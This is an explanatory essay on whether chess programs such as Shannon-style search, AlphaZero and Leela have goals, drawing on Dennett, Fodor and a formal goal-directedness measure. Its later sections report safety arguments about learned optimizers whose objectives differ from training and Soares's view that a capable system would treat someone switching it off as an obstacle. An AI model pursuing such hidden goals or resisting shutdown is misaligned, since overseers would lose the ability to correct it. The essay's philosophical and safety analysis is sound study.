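# Implicit and explicit goals in learned systems: does a chess program need the concept "queen" to pursue winning?

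## How game programs choose a move, and where the queen appears in them

A system has an explicit goal when one of its internal states represents that goal and the processes that choose its actions use that state. A goal is implicit when the system's behaviour serves it but the system has no such state. Philosophers disagree over whether implicit goals are goals at all. The disagreement matters in AI safety because developers train neural networks instead of writing them line by line, and a trained network may pursue things that nobody programmed it to pursue and that nobody can identify by reading its code. Chess is the usual small example. A program can repeatedly win its opponent's queen without containing anything that means "win the queen", and the philosopher Daniel Dennett made a well-known remark about a similar program.

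Goals can also be final or instrumental. A system pursues a final goal for its own sake, such as winning the game, and an instrumental goal because it helps to achieve another goal, such as capturing the opponent's queen to win the game. A human player who tries to capture the queen has both kinds of goal, and will abandon the capture on seeing a checkmate. Whether a program has either kind depends a good deal on how it chooses its moves.

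### A position with a fork

One position will do for all the programs below. Capital letters are White's pieces, small letters are Black's, and it is White's turn.

```
8  q . . . k . . .
7  . . . . . p p p
6  . . . . . . . .
5  . . . N . . . .
4  . . . . . . . .
3  . . . . . . . .
2  . . . . . P P P
1  . . . . . . K .
   a b c d e f g h
```

White has a king on g1, a knight (N) on d5 and three pawns. Black has a king on e8, a queen on a8 and three pawns. White is in trouble because the queen attacks the knight along the diagonal and can also move to a1, which is checkmate.

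White has sixteen legal moves, and one of them rescues White's position. The knight moves to c7, written Nc7+ (the plus sign marks a check, an attack on the king). From there it attacks the king and the queen at once, which is called a fork. Black cannot capture the knight, so the king has to move to one of four squares, and White then takes the queen. Any chess player would say that White played Nc7+ to win the queen.

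### Search with piece values: program A

Claude Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, described the design that the strongest chess programs went on to use for decades. It combines an evaluation function, which gives a position a score without playing it out, with a search, which tries out sequences of moves and replies before the program chooses. Shannon offered an evaluation function as an illustration. With Δ for White's number minus Black's, it comes to this:

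$$f = 200\,\Delta K + 9\,\Delta Q + 5\,\Delta R + 3\,(\Delta B + \Delta N) + \Delta P - \tfrac{1}{2}(\Delta D + \Delta S + \Delta I) + \tfrac{1}{10}\,\Delta M + \dots$$

The letters K, Q, R, B, N and P stand for the numbers of kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I are the numbers of pawns with structural weaknesses, and M is the number of legal moves. A queen is worth 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3, and a pawn 1. The king is worth 200, more than everything else together. This is how Shannon included checkmate, the "ultimate goal" of the game, in a formula that otherwise measures material and mobility.

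The search follows the minimax rule. White picks the move with the highest score on the assumption that Black will answer with the reply that makes the score lowest. For one move by each side, White maximises over its own moves $M_i$ the minimum over Black's replies $M_{ij}$:

$$\max_{M_i}\,\min_{M_{ij}}\, f(M_{ij}M_iP)$$

Deeper searches add more layers of max and min. The program uses the evaluation function to score only the positions at the bottom, then works back from those scores to choose its next move.

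To keep the sums short, this program, called program A, uses only the piece values. In the fork position White has a knight, Black has a queen, and the pawns cancel, so the count is 3 − 9 = −6. At a depth of one half-move (one move by one side), program A gives all sixteen moves the same score, −6, because none of them captures anything.

At depth two, Program A already plays the forking move, Nc7+, although its search does not reach the capture of the queen. If the knight stays on d5, Black takes it and the count falls to −9. If the knight goes anywhere other than c7, Black either captures it, again for −9, or takes the pawn on g2 along the diagonal that the knight has just opened, for −7. After Nc7+, Black must move the king and can take nothing, so the count stays at −6. At depth three, the search includes the capture of the queen. White takes it after each of Black's four king moves,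 for +3, and no other first move gets above −6. Both searches choose Nc7+, so an onlooker could not tell them apart by the move alone.

The +3 overstates White's gain and does not prove a win. If Black answers the check by moving the king to d7, White takes the queen on a8, and the king moves to c6, where it guards both squares to which the knight could escape. Black then captures the knight, and the count at the eighth half-move is 0. White is still much better off than with any other first move. Shannon expected such problems. He granted that principles about piece values have only "a kind of statistical validity", and he warned that a count in the middle of an exchange is meaningless, since a player who has just captured a queen may be about to lose one. The −7 above is an example, because if Black's queen takes the pawn on g2, White's king takes the queen. Shannon's improved design therefore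 continues a line of play, within limits, until no check is available and no piece is under attack by a less valuable one.

Shannon deliberately left forks out of the formula, along with discovered checks and some pins, because examining specific lines of play accounts for them better. Program A scores every position, whether or not anyone can win a queen in it, and finds forks by comparing those scores. Shannon noted that the same kind of calculation makes a machine of this type readily sacrifice its queen if it gains more material later, or gives checkmate, within the depth that it searches.

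Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was program A on an enormous scale. Grandmasters contributed the features that its evaluation function scored, its makers carefully tuned the weights, and it searched with alpha-beta, a version of minimax that skips branches that provably cannot affect the choice. Stockfish, the champion program of 2016, had much the same design, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). One part of Stockfish came fairly close to a rule about queens. It ranked captures partly by the value of the captured piece, so its search examined captures of a queen early. This rule only set the order in which the search examined moves, and the scores still decided which move the program played.

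### Search that scores only finished games: program B

Program B also searches by minimax, but it has no piece values. It scores a position only when the game has ended: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. It needs only the rules of chess and the result. Shannon pointed out that such a program would play perfectly, because the rules force every game to end and the program can work backwards from the endings. He also showed that nobody could run it. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position and games of about 40 moves a side, there are some $10^{120}$ lines of play from the starting position. At one line per microsecond, the first move would take more than $10^{90}$ years.

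In the fork position, program B's search gives no information until depth two, where it can discard five of the sixteen moves, including Nf4, because they allow the queen to give mate on a1. It cannot rank the other eleven until their branches also reach finished games, and after Nc7+ the end of the game is probably dozens of half-moves away, whereas program A needed to search only three.

Given unlimited time, though, program B would also play Nc7+ and take the queen, because every other move leaves White with a knight, or less, against a queen. It would do this without assigning the queen a numerical value. It scores every win as +1, whether White wins with an extra queen or an extra pawn.

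Small versions of program B exist, called endgame tablebases. Programmers compute them by working back exhaustively from finished games, and they give the optimal move in every position with up to six, sometimes seven, pieces. They don't cover the fork position, which has ten.

### A trained network that picks the move in one pass: program C

AlphaZero, which the company DeepMind presented in 2017, gets round the $10^{120}$ lines of play by learning. In place of a hand-written evaluation function it has a neural network with two outputs:

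$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

Here $s$ is the position and $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. The output $\mathbf{p}$ gives each legal move a probability, and the output $v$ predicts the result of the game. A network that produces $\mathbf{p}$ is called a policy network, and one that produces $v$ is called a value network. AlphaZero uses a single network for both.

The input is a stack of 119 grids, each 8 × 8, which *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes in detail. Twelve of the grids mark where the pieces currently stand, one for each of the six piece types on each side. In the fork position, the grid for the opponent's queens has a one at a8 and zeros everywhere else. The remaining grids record the seven preceding positions and things like castling rights and repetitions.

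AlphaZero chooses a move by running a Monte Carlo tree search, guided by its network, that simulates many lines of play from the current position. Each simulation favours moves that have had few visits, have a high probability from the policy output, and have led to high values so far. At the end of the line, the value output scores the position, and the search adds that score to the average for each move in the line. In training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move and then chose a move based on how often the search had visited each option.

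The training starts from random parameters. AlphaZero plays against itself, the rules fix the result $z$ of each game as −1, 0 or +1, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make this quantity small:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The term $(z-v)^2$ grows as the predicted result $v$ gets further from the actual result $z$. The term with $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, the search's distribution over moves, grows when the network's move probabilities differ from that distribution. The last term penalizes large parameters, and none of the terms counts material.

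Such a network learns to play a fork roughly as follows. Players who lose their queen for a knight usually lose the game, so training lowers $v$ for their side in such positions. McGrath and colleagues found that early in training AlphaZero's value output depends mainly on material. Once $v$ depends on material, simulations that include Nc7+ and the queen's capture return high values, the search visits Nc7+ more often, and training moves the move probabilities towards those visit counts. After enough games, the network gives the forking move a high probability from the board position alone, without the search it first needed to find the move.

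AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, although it searched about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish searched 70 million. Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is a reproduction of AlphaZero for which volunteers donate the computing power. By 2020, according to *Road to Perfection* (2021), Leela had passed AlphaZero's published strength.

Program C is a network of this kind with the search switched off. The documentation of Leela Chess Zero, a real engine, lists a mode that does this by evaluating one position and playing the move with the highest policy value. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues report in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that a version of Leela with 109 million parameters reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess with a single pass through the network for each move. A fork like Nc7+ is elementary for a player of that strength.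 The developers trained this network to match the searches of an earlier model, not on games of its own, so whatever it learned about winning came through that model.

The design does not determine how a single pass arrives at the move. Shannon imagined one extreme, a "dictionary" of all possible chess positions, about $10^{43}$ of them, with the correct move entered beside each. A machine with that dictionary would win queens whenever it was right to, by looking up the position and copying out the move. Program C's 109 million parameters are too few to store the entries, so it must rely on features that many positions share. These features might be quite shallow. Jenner and colleagues mention that a network might learn to play knight forks purely from their geometry, because forks are often good, without regard to what happens next. The network might instead compute something about the capture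 that follows, but the move would be Nc7+ in both cases.

### The queen as input, as number and as target

Every chess program represents the queen in its input or its rules, because the queen is part of the game. Shannon's board code writes a white queen as 5 and a black queen as −5, and a subprogram lists the squares to which a queen can move. He noted that this subprogram could be built from the ones for the bishop and the rook. AlphaZero receives the queens' positions as a grid. In the encoding of its output, 56 of the 73 planes that represent moves are labelled "queen moves". This label is for human readers and covers any piece's move along a rank, file or diagonal, including a pawn's step forward.

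Program A also contains the queen as the number 9 in its evaluation function. The 5 only identifies the queen, so replacing it throughout the program with an unused number would not change any game. The 9 is used to rank outcomes, and replacing it with a 2 would make program A start trading its queen for a knight whenever it could. Only the 9, then, could count as part of the program's goal. Program B has no equivalent of the 9. Nobody wrote one into program C either, though training may have produced one.

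For "win the queen" to be a target, a program would need an item that appears when there is a chance to win the queen, guides the choice of moves while the chance lasts, and goes away when the queen is gone or no longer worth the trouble. One could write such a program. Near the end of his paper, Shannon sketched a machine that keeps an up-to-date analysis of the position, with entries such as "this knight is pinned" or "that rook has to guard the back rank", and uses the entries to call up suitable moves. An entry recording that Black's king and queen both stand a knight's jump from c7, together with a routine that tries to bring a knight there, would be a target. Shannon thought such a program would be much more efficient, but that writing one would take a formidable analysis of the game. Programs A and B have no such entry. Nobody wrote one into program C, but training may have built one.

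### Three questions to keep apart

The statement that a program "is after the queen" can mean at least three things, and the programs above show that they come apart.

One question is whether the system has a concept of the queen, meaning an internal state that stands for the category and that the system uses across many situations. For program C, a trained network, the input doesn't settle this. The input grid marks where the queens are, but what the later layers do with that information remains to be found out. In programs A and B, a person can point to the relevant lines of code. Whether a piece code and a list of moves amount to a concept depends partly on how much the word "concept" is taken to require.

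Another question is whether the system has winning the queen as a goal. Having a concept of the queen is not enough, since program B distinguishes queens from rooks in its rules but its scores favour neither. In program A, the 9 assigned to a queen always counts in favour of positions in which Black has no queen, and the search steers towards them, but no new part of the program appears when a queen can be won. Program A therefore has the goal in the fork position if goals are patterns in behaviour, but not if a goal requires an explicit representation of the outcome, because the program contains only a weight in a sum.

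Program B, which could not be said to care about queens at all, has the best claim to having winning as a goal, because its search scores only the result of the game. Program A has a stand-in for winning, the 200 points on the king. Program C was trained on the result, through $z$, but the finished network receives no $z$ when it plays. Its value output estimates the result, but a program that plays the top policy move doesn't use that estimate. If program C has winning as its final goal, that goal must be somewhere in the computation from board to move. Otherwise, winning only shaped which moves the network learned to play.

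## Goals as patterns in behaviour

In "A Cure for the Common Code" (in *Brainstorms*, 1978), Daniel Dennett reports a chess program designer's remark about a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." Chess teachers warn beginners against this because the opponent can gain time by attacking the queen with one piece after another. The remark was useful because one could usually count on chasing that program's queen around the board. The program contained many explicit representations, but none meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". Dennett says such features are, "in an entirely innocent way", emergent properties of the program's computations. Robert Cummins's "Inexplicit Information" (1986) starts from this passage and distinguishes several ways a program could carry such information without representing it.

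By "innocent" Dennett means that nothing mysterious is going on. He doesn't explain how the rival program worked, but Shannon's evaluation function shows how easily the habit can arise. Suppose a program looks one half-move ahead and counts only material and mobility, with a tenth of a point for each legal move. Both sides open by advancing the king's pawn two squares. If White then moves a knight to f3, the usual choice, White has 27 legal moves and Black has 29 (counting each side as if it were its turn), so the score is −0.2. If White moves the queen to h5 instead, White has 39 and Black has 26. The score is then +1.3, the highest available, so the program brings its queen out on the second move. A sensible opponent defends the attacked pawn and starts chasing the queen. The habit follows from the arithmetic, although no line of the program concerns the opening or where the queen should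 go.

### Predicting a program without looking inside

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) uses a chess computer to explain three ways of predicting what a thing will do. Taking the physical stance means working from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature, which would be hopelessly laborious for a computer. Taking the design stance means following the program's instructions and assuming that nothing breaks down. Taking the intentional stance means attributing goals and information to the machine and working out the most rational move given both. Dennett thought that the best chess computers of the time were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so an opponent's best hope was to treat the machine rather like an intelligent human player.

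Such a prediction depends on the goals ascribed to the machine (checkmate, winning pieces, defence), the constraints (in chess, the rules and the starting position), and the information the machine has. In the fork position, a player who assumes that White wants to gain material and avoid mate, and that White knows where the pieces stand, will predict Nc7+, whichever program is playing White. Program A plays this move if it searches two or three half-moves deep, program B plays it given unlimited time, and program C almost certainly plays it.

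For Dennett, something is an intentional system only in relation to somebody's strategy for predicting it. He thought it was misplaced to doubt whether the computer "really" has beliefs and desires, because his definition requires only that ascribing them helps to explain and predict what it does. Calling the beliefs "belief-analogues" instead would not change any prediction. He didn't claim that the computer was a good model of a mind. Unlike any human or animal, it only plays chess, so he called its rationality "pinched and artificial".

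The designer's remark, "It thinks it should get its queen out early", attributes a mistake to the machine, whereas the simplest version of this strategy assumes that the machine plays the best move. Dennett allowed for mistakes by starting with a high estimate of the machine's rationality and lowering it wherever the machine's play reveals flaws. The remark is a correction of this kind, and an opponent who makes it will predict the program better than one who expects perfect chess.

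On this view, program A's goal of winning the queen is instrumental if the program predictably passes up the capture when something better is available. Jerry Fodor, whose book Dennett reviewed in *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics* (1988), thought successful prediction was not enough. He held that beliefs and desires are real internal states that cause behaviour.

### Thermostats, Deep Blue and long tasks

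Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use "want" in much the same way as Dennett. In *Learning to Want*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they say that an AI wants something if it behaves as though it does. Such an AI reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes, anticipates obstacles and adapts when circumstances change. They leave open whether it has feelings.

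Yudkowsky and Soares's simplest case, in *The Road to Wanting*, is a thermostat that keeps a house between 70°F and 74°F. It can do this without representing the temperature as a number. Two thin strips of different metals, welded together, bend as they warm or cool, and the bending trips a switch for the heater or the air conditioner. Yudkowsky and Soares call this behaviour a little like wanting. A rock rolling downhill doesn't qualify, though it would start to if it kept changing course to avoid getting stuck in ravines. The thermostat doesn't predict, compare plans or learn, and if its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it will run the heater forever. Animals that learn from failure and foresee consequences come closer to wanting, which they treat as a matter of degree.

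Deep Blue predicted and searched. In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe it as behaving as though it "wants to win", although it had no passion for chess and no desire to prove itself. They also distinguish its goal from those of its engineers, who wanted to beat Kasparov for scientific fame and promotion, among other things, while Deep Blue only steered what happened on the chessboard.

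Kasparov himself relied on a more detailed account of the machine's goals. After beating an early version of Deep Blue in 1996, with three wins and one loss, he explained that he had tried to give it no concrete goal to calculate towards. If it could not find a way to win material, attack the king or pursue some other programmed priority, he wrote, "the computer drifts planlessly and gets into trouble". He was taking the intentional stance, and attributing these smaller goals to the machine gave him an advantage that lasted until the rematch. Someone who attributed only the goal of winning to it would not have expected it to drift, since a player can want to win in a quiet position too. Program A drifts in much the same way in the fork position if it searches only one half-move ahead.

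In an earlier forum post, *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense*, Soares (writing as So8res, 2023) argued that the AI systems of the time were poor at long tasks, such as large engineering projects, for the same reason that they did not seem to want much. Obstacles keep arising during a long task in an unpredictable world. A system that switches to a new target at every obstacle will not finish, so one that does finish must keep returning to the same target, which is what Soares means by wanting "in the behaviorist sense". Chess is his example of a task on which AI already did this. A program that wins however its opponent moves is reliably steering the board into positions in which the opponent is checkmated.

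Soares admits that the point seems almost tautological to him, and as he defines the words, it nearly is. The definition does not settle whether the target stays the same from one kind of task to the next. He also claims, with even less argument, that a system need not pursue the target it was trained on. An alien might have thought early humans were trying to have as many descendants as possible. Later humans invented birth control, which showed that people had been pursuing other things, such as good meals and the admiration of friends, that used to go along with having descendants.

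### Putting a number on it

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a formal measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Under MEG, a system is goal-directed towards an outcome to the extent that we can predict its choices better by assuming it is trying to bring about that outcome than by guessing at random.

To apply it to a single choice among $n$ chess moves, one first picks a possible goal and gives each move $m$ a utility $U(m)$, its expected success at that goal. Next comes a model of how a player with that goal would choose. Weak players have goals too, so the model has to cover every level of skill. For each level, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy (the one with the highest entropy) that achieves that level of success, so as to assume nothing else about the player. For a single choice these policies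 have the form

$$\pi_\beta(m) = \frac{e^{\beta U(m)}}{\sum_{m'} e^{\beta U(m')}}$$

With $\beta = 0$ the imagined player moves at random, and as $\beta$ grows it plays the best move more and more often. The last step is to find the $\beta$ that best predicts the real system's policy $\pi$, and to subtract the score of a random guess:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}_{m \sim \pi}\left[\log \pi_\beta(m) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

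MacDermott and colleagues consider a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, its score is 0.19. If it always does so, its score is 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, which is the maximum for a choice between two options.

The fork position has sixteen moves, and only Nc7+ wins the queen. Let $U$ be 1 for that move and 0 for the rest. A program that always plays Nc7+ scores log 16, or 2.77. One that plays it 80% of the time and otherwise picks at random among the other fifteen scores 1.73. One that always moves at random scores 0.

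The score of 2.77 is not strong evidence that the first program is after the queen in particular, because other goals score just as well. "Put a knight on c7" also scores 2.77. So does "get the best possible result", because every other move leaves White much worse off. "Give check" scores slightly lower, at 2.08, because two of the sixteen moves give check and the hypothesis doesn't determine which of them the program will choose.

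Testing the program in more positions helps tell the two goals apart. Suppose it also meets, equally often, a position with sixteen legal moves in which taking the queen allows checkmate and only one other move saves the game. If it forks in the first position and finds the saving move in the second, "get the best possible result" still scores 2.77. "Win the queen" drops to 0.73, because any $\beta$ that makes the fork likely also makes the losing capture likely. If winning the queen is an instrumental goal, the program should pursue it only when doing so helps.

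Behaviour cannot separate an instrumental goal from a final one in this way if a decision can affect the final outcome only through the intermediate variable. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the system then scores at least as high for the intermediate variable as for the final one. If White's moves could affect the result of a game only through whether White wins the queen, a program directed at winning the game would score at least as high for winning the queen. The position with the disastrous capture shows that chess does not meet this condition.

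Multiplying all the utilities by ten leaves the MEG score unchanged, so a queen can count 9 or 90 as long as everything else changes in proportion. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it, because MEG measures how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident, whether the mouse moves toward the cheese or away from it. Easy goals yield little evidence. In a test on a grid of 4 by 10 squares, MacDermott and colleagues found that the score of an optimal policy for reaching the goal region fell as they widened the region, since more policies would have done well. The extreme case in chess is a position with only one legal move, where the score is log 1, which is zero.

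MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge limits to their measure. Any system that always makes the same choice in the same situation gets the maximum score when measured against its own actions. Shannon's imaginary dictionary of positions would get that score for making exactly the moves entered in it, so the outcomes measured have to lie beyond the moves themselves. The score also depends on which situations the system meets, and a goal that predicts its behaviour well in those may fail in others. Their algorithm also has to work out how good each state is for players of various strengths. This is feasible in a small grid but not for the whole of chess, which makes it impractical to compute how strongly Leela is directed at winning.

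### The objection that chess programs have no goals

The forum post *Chess bots do not have goals* criticises "The Problem", an essay on the dangers of AI from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), for describing chess programs as trying to win. The post points out that after training, a chess program gets no reward for winning and no feedback for losing. If its opponent makes an illegal move, it neither claims the game nor cheats in return. It doesn't try to frustrate a human opponent or seek out more games to win. It also does nothing if someone flips over the board in the middle of a game, swaps the pieces around or refuses to make its moves for it.

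The post's author accepts that "trying to win" explains a program's choices among legal chess moves very well, but sees a problem with extending the description to the rest of the world. Many utility functions rank legal moves the same way but differ on everything else, and only a few of them would produce behaviour that looks like trying to win outside the game. Training on chess cannot favour those few. If anything, it works against them, because any part of the network that dealt with the outside world would not help it play chess.

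One of the weaker items on the list is the post's claim that the program doesn't know that the positions it receives come from the same game, since AlphaZero's input includes the seven preceding positions. The complaint that programs don't set traps for weaker opponents is more interesting, because setting a trap takes only legal moves. Minimax assumes the best reply, so it gives no extra value to a trap that a perfect opponent would avoid. Program B scores every loss as −1, so in a lost position it would rate being mated at once the same as holding out for fifty moves, during which the opponent might blunder. A person who wanted to win, or at least not to lose, would hold out. So "trying to win" can mispredict even a program's moves, and "playing as if the opponent will make no mistakes" predicts them better.

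The objection also creates a dilemma for Soares. If a chess program counts as wanting to win, then knowing that a system wants something, in his sense, helps very little in predicting how it will behave in the world at large. If it doesn't count, then a system can plan far ahead without wanting anything, and we can no longer assume that a system that is good at long tasks also wants things.

### What the dispute is about

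A MIRI staff member who had worked on "The Problem" replied under the post that chess systems are safe "because they're not very general" and "not because they aren't pursuing goals". According to the reply, chess systems have so few possible outputs that someone could list them all in advance and check that none is dangerous, which nobody can do for a general system. "The Problem" used chess only to answer people who say that AI will never outdo humans at a cognitive task or never pursue a goal robustly over a long time. It did not claim that a chess program would turn on people if it became good enough.

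This answers much of the list. The program has no output for claiming the game or arranging another one, and Dennett's predictions always depend on the constraints under which a system chooses. MacDermott and colleagues likewise prove that a system always scores zero for an outcome it cannot affect. A prisoner who makes no attempt to leave a locked cell may still want to get out. But the comparison only goes so far, because the prisoner would leave if someone opened the door, and nothing comparable follows about the chess program. The post's author made a similar point in reply: what matters is how narrow the training was, and the number of outputs is beside the point. (The author's example, a language model trained to play chess, raises questions of its own.)

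The two sides define "goal" differently. For the MIRI staff member, as for Yudkowsky and Soares, a program has the goal of winning if it reliably steers towards wins by the means it has. The post's author counts something as goal-oriented only if a simple utility function describes what it does, in the real world as well as on the board. The author also considers a looser definition, which counts a system as oriented to an outcome if it moves towards that outcome more than away from it, but finds this too weak to support predictions about the long run. For existing chess programs, this part of the dispute is only about the meaning of the word, because both sides expect the program to play for a win on the board and do nothing off it, and both consider it safe.

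Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. Some of their counterexamples rely on how MEG treats special cases. In a maze without cheese, a mouse looking for cheese behaves no differently from one walking at random. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, every path reaches it equally well. Rajcic and Søgaard regard such problems as technical and fairly easy to fix. One remedy they discuss, from Tom Everitt and colleagues, is to measure first what a system can do, and then how fully it uses those abilities for the goal. That would help with program A at a depth of one half-move, which cannot search far enough ahead to win the queen.

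Their deeper objection concerns how finely to describe a goal. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. A chess program might be after the queen, the most valuable piece it can get, or a higher count of material. Test positions can separate some of these, as the position with the disastrous capture separated winning the queen from getting the best result. But one can always add another condition to the description, and no finite set of games rules out every variant. Rajcic and Søgaard add that a second agent makes the modelling much harder, because each agent's best choice depends on what the other will do. A chess program always faces an opponent, so anyone judging how well a move serves the goal of winning must assume something about the opponent's reply.

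They argue that looking inside the system would not help, because different systems can pursue the same goal by quite different internal means. As an illustration, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is thin support for such a broad claim, because the networks were simple classifiers that chose no actions over time, and a method that fails on raw weights may still succeed on a network's activations.

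The conclusion that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a model fits a system is less damaging to Dennett's view than it sounds, because he always made the ascription of goals relative to a predictor's strategy. The MEG score is also the same whoever computes it, once someone has fixed the positions, the possible moves and the supposed goal. But Rajcic and Søgaard do undermine the inference from a high score to the claim that the system contains that goal rather than one of the many others that would have predicted the same moves. They accept that such measures can still be useful if people state their assumptions.

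Disagreement remains about systems with more options than a chess program has. Suppose one of a network's outputs could stop the opponent's clock or start another game. The post's author sees no reason to expect that training on chess would lead the network to use such an output to win. Soares considers a different case, a system good enough to complete long tasks in a world full of surprises. He expects such a system to treat anything in its way as an obstacle, including a person who tries to switch it off. The games of existing chess programs give little evidence either way, because no chess program has had such a choice.

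## Goals as internal representations

An onlooker can predict Nc7+ by assuming that White wants to win the queen. Jerry Fodor thought this assumption explains the move only if something inside White represents winning the queen and helps to cause the move. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)*, he was an influential critic of behaviourism who later argued that the core of our everyday talk about beliefs and desires is true and compatible with a purely physical mind.

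### Fodor's argument

In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor starts with how we ordinarily explain actions. If someone wants P, believes that P won't happen unless they do Q, and believes that they can do Q, then other things being equal they will try to do Q. White wants to win the queen, believes that only Nc7+ will do it, and so plays Nc7+. The explanation works because the want and the belief are both about winning the queen. If White wanted to win a pawn instead, the move would not follow. The process that leads from these states to the move must therefore match what they are about, and Fodor asks how a physical mechanism could do that.

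He finds the answer in computers. A symbol has a physical shape, and a machine can respond to the shape alone, much as a lock responds to the shape of a key. Logicians had shown that, within limits, rules about the shapes of symbols can keep to valid inferences. An engineer can therefore build a machine that goes from true premises to true conclusions although each of its steps depends only on shape. Fodor proposes that thinking works this way. To believe something is to have an internal symbol for it in one role (in the "belief box", as he puts it), and to want it is to have the same symbol in another role. A train of thought is a series of such symbols in which each helps to cause the next. Without the symbols there is nothing for the mechanism to work on, hence his slogan, "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". ("Intentional" here means being about something.)

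According to the slogan, behaving regularly is not enough for something to have beliefs or goals. Planets move as Kepler's laws describe, but no state of a planet both represents those laws and helps to move it. Chandler (2000) reports in *On Being Inexplicit* that this is why Fodor denies that planets know the laws.

### Rules that a program follows without representing them

Dennett's remark about the program that brought its queen out early looks like a counterexample, because the description was useful even though the program contained no such thought. One of Fodor's two answers is that a theory of belief only has to fit the core cases. Chemists identify water with H₂O, although the water in the Charles River is far from pure. Similarly, people may say that a program "thinks" something when none of its internal states has that content, but such talk isn't a causal explanation. Chandler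 drily summarises this hedge as the claim that attributions of belief pick out internal representations "except when they don't".

Fodor's other answer separates a program's rules from its data. A chess program computes over representations of the current position and possible later ones, so these must be explicit. "Get the queen out early" describes how the program moves from one such representation to the next. If the program never consults that rule as a step in its computation, the rule need not be represented, but then it is not one of the program's thoughts either.

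Fodor has to allow some unrepresented rules, because otherwise no system could act. Suppose a chess program stored the sentence "play the move with the highest score" in its memory. Something would have to read the sentence and act on it. If that required another stored sentence, such as "when a stored rule picks out a move, play it", something would have to act on that one too, and so on without end. The post *Created Already In Motion* retells Lewis Carroll's 1895 story about this problem. A tortoise accepts two premises but not the conclusion that follows from them. Achilles gets it to accept a further premise, that if the first two are true then the conclusion must be true. The tortoise still doesn't accept the conclusion, so Achilles adds another premise. Adding premises never helps, because something still has to draw the conclusion, which a computer's circuits do because of how they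 are built.

People also follow principles they have not formulated. tsvibt (2023) quotes a passage in which the mathematician Georg Cantor makes an infinite sequence of arbitrary choices, for which no rule was possible, without noticing that he needed a new principle to justify this. Mathematicians later stated this principle as an axiom, and could then argue about whether to accept it.

The concession matters for goals because program A's most general tendency, to go for the highest score, is itself a rule that the program executes. Program A reads the positions and piece values as data, but the comparison of scores is built into the search, and no data represents high scores as good. Even a system that satisfies Fodor, then, pursues goals partly because of how it is built.

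Dennett holds that selection can produce a sensible rule of thought without anyone or anything representing it, just as a bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics without containing them. This could also be true of a trained network, since training keeps whatever works. Fodor's argument shows what a system needs if it reasons from wants and beliefs to actions, but not that every good chess player reasons that way.

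### Optimizers and internally represented goals

AI safety researchers have used a similar requirement for a more practical purpose, to predict how a system will behave in situations it didn't encounter in training. In *Risks from Learned Optimization*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on "some objective function that is explicitly represented within the system". A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because it doesn't search for ways to do so. Their main concern is that training might produce a network that is itself an optimizer (a "mesa-optimizer"), and that its objective might differ from the one used to train it.

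Program A is an optimizer under this definition, and its objective is its evaluation function, the material count. Program B is also an optimizer, with the result of the game as its objective. AlphaZero qualifies when its tree search is on, because the search looks for moves that lead to positions with a high value output. Program C is less clear. It has no hand-written search, so it qualifies only if the network learned to search within a single pass, using an objective it also learned.

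Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, warn that future systems could learn "misaligned internally-represented goals" that carry over to situations outside their training. Their phrase requires the goal to be represented but doesn't mention search. Program B's score for a win would qualify most easily, though a programmer put it there. Program A's closest candidates are its piece values. Program C would qualify if some internal state represented an outcome, such as checkmate, and guided the program's moves towards that outcome.

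An obvious objection to the 2019 definition is that some very capable systems don't search. A program that only looks up moves in an endgame tablebase plays perfectly without being an optimizer. *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence* (Spitzer, 2016) describes another example, Rodney Brooks's mobile robots, which coped with ordinary surroundings that earlier robots couldn't handle. The earlier robots built a model of the world, and a central processor reasoned about it together with the robot's represented goals. Brooks instead gave his robots several layers of control, each of which sensed and acted on its own. Brooks concluded that intelligent behaviour needs "no explicit representation of either the world or the intentions of the system". Spitzer thinks this goes too far, since anything that conveys information about the surroundings is a representation of some sort. But his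 argument doesn't show that the robots represent goals, because a robot can represent a wall without representing where it is trying to go.

The definition could be defended as picking out systems that go wrong in a particular way, rather than all capable systems. A search can find good moves in positions that nobody anticipated, so if its objective is wrong, it will find good ways of achieving the wrong thing. A lookup table has no move for a position it doesn't contain. This is a fair reason to study optimizers separately, but program C weakens it, because it copes with many positions it never saw in training, whether or not it searches. Excluding program C by definition would leave open what it would do in an unfamiliar situation.

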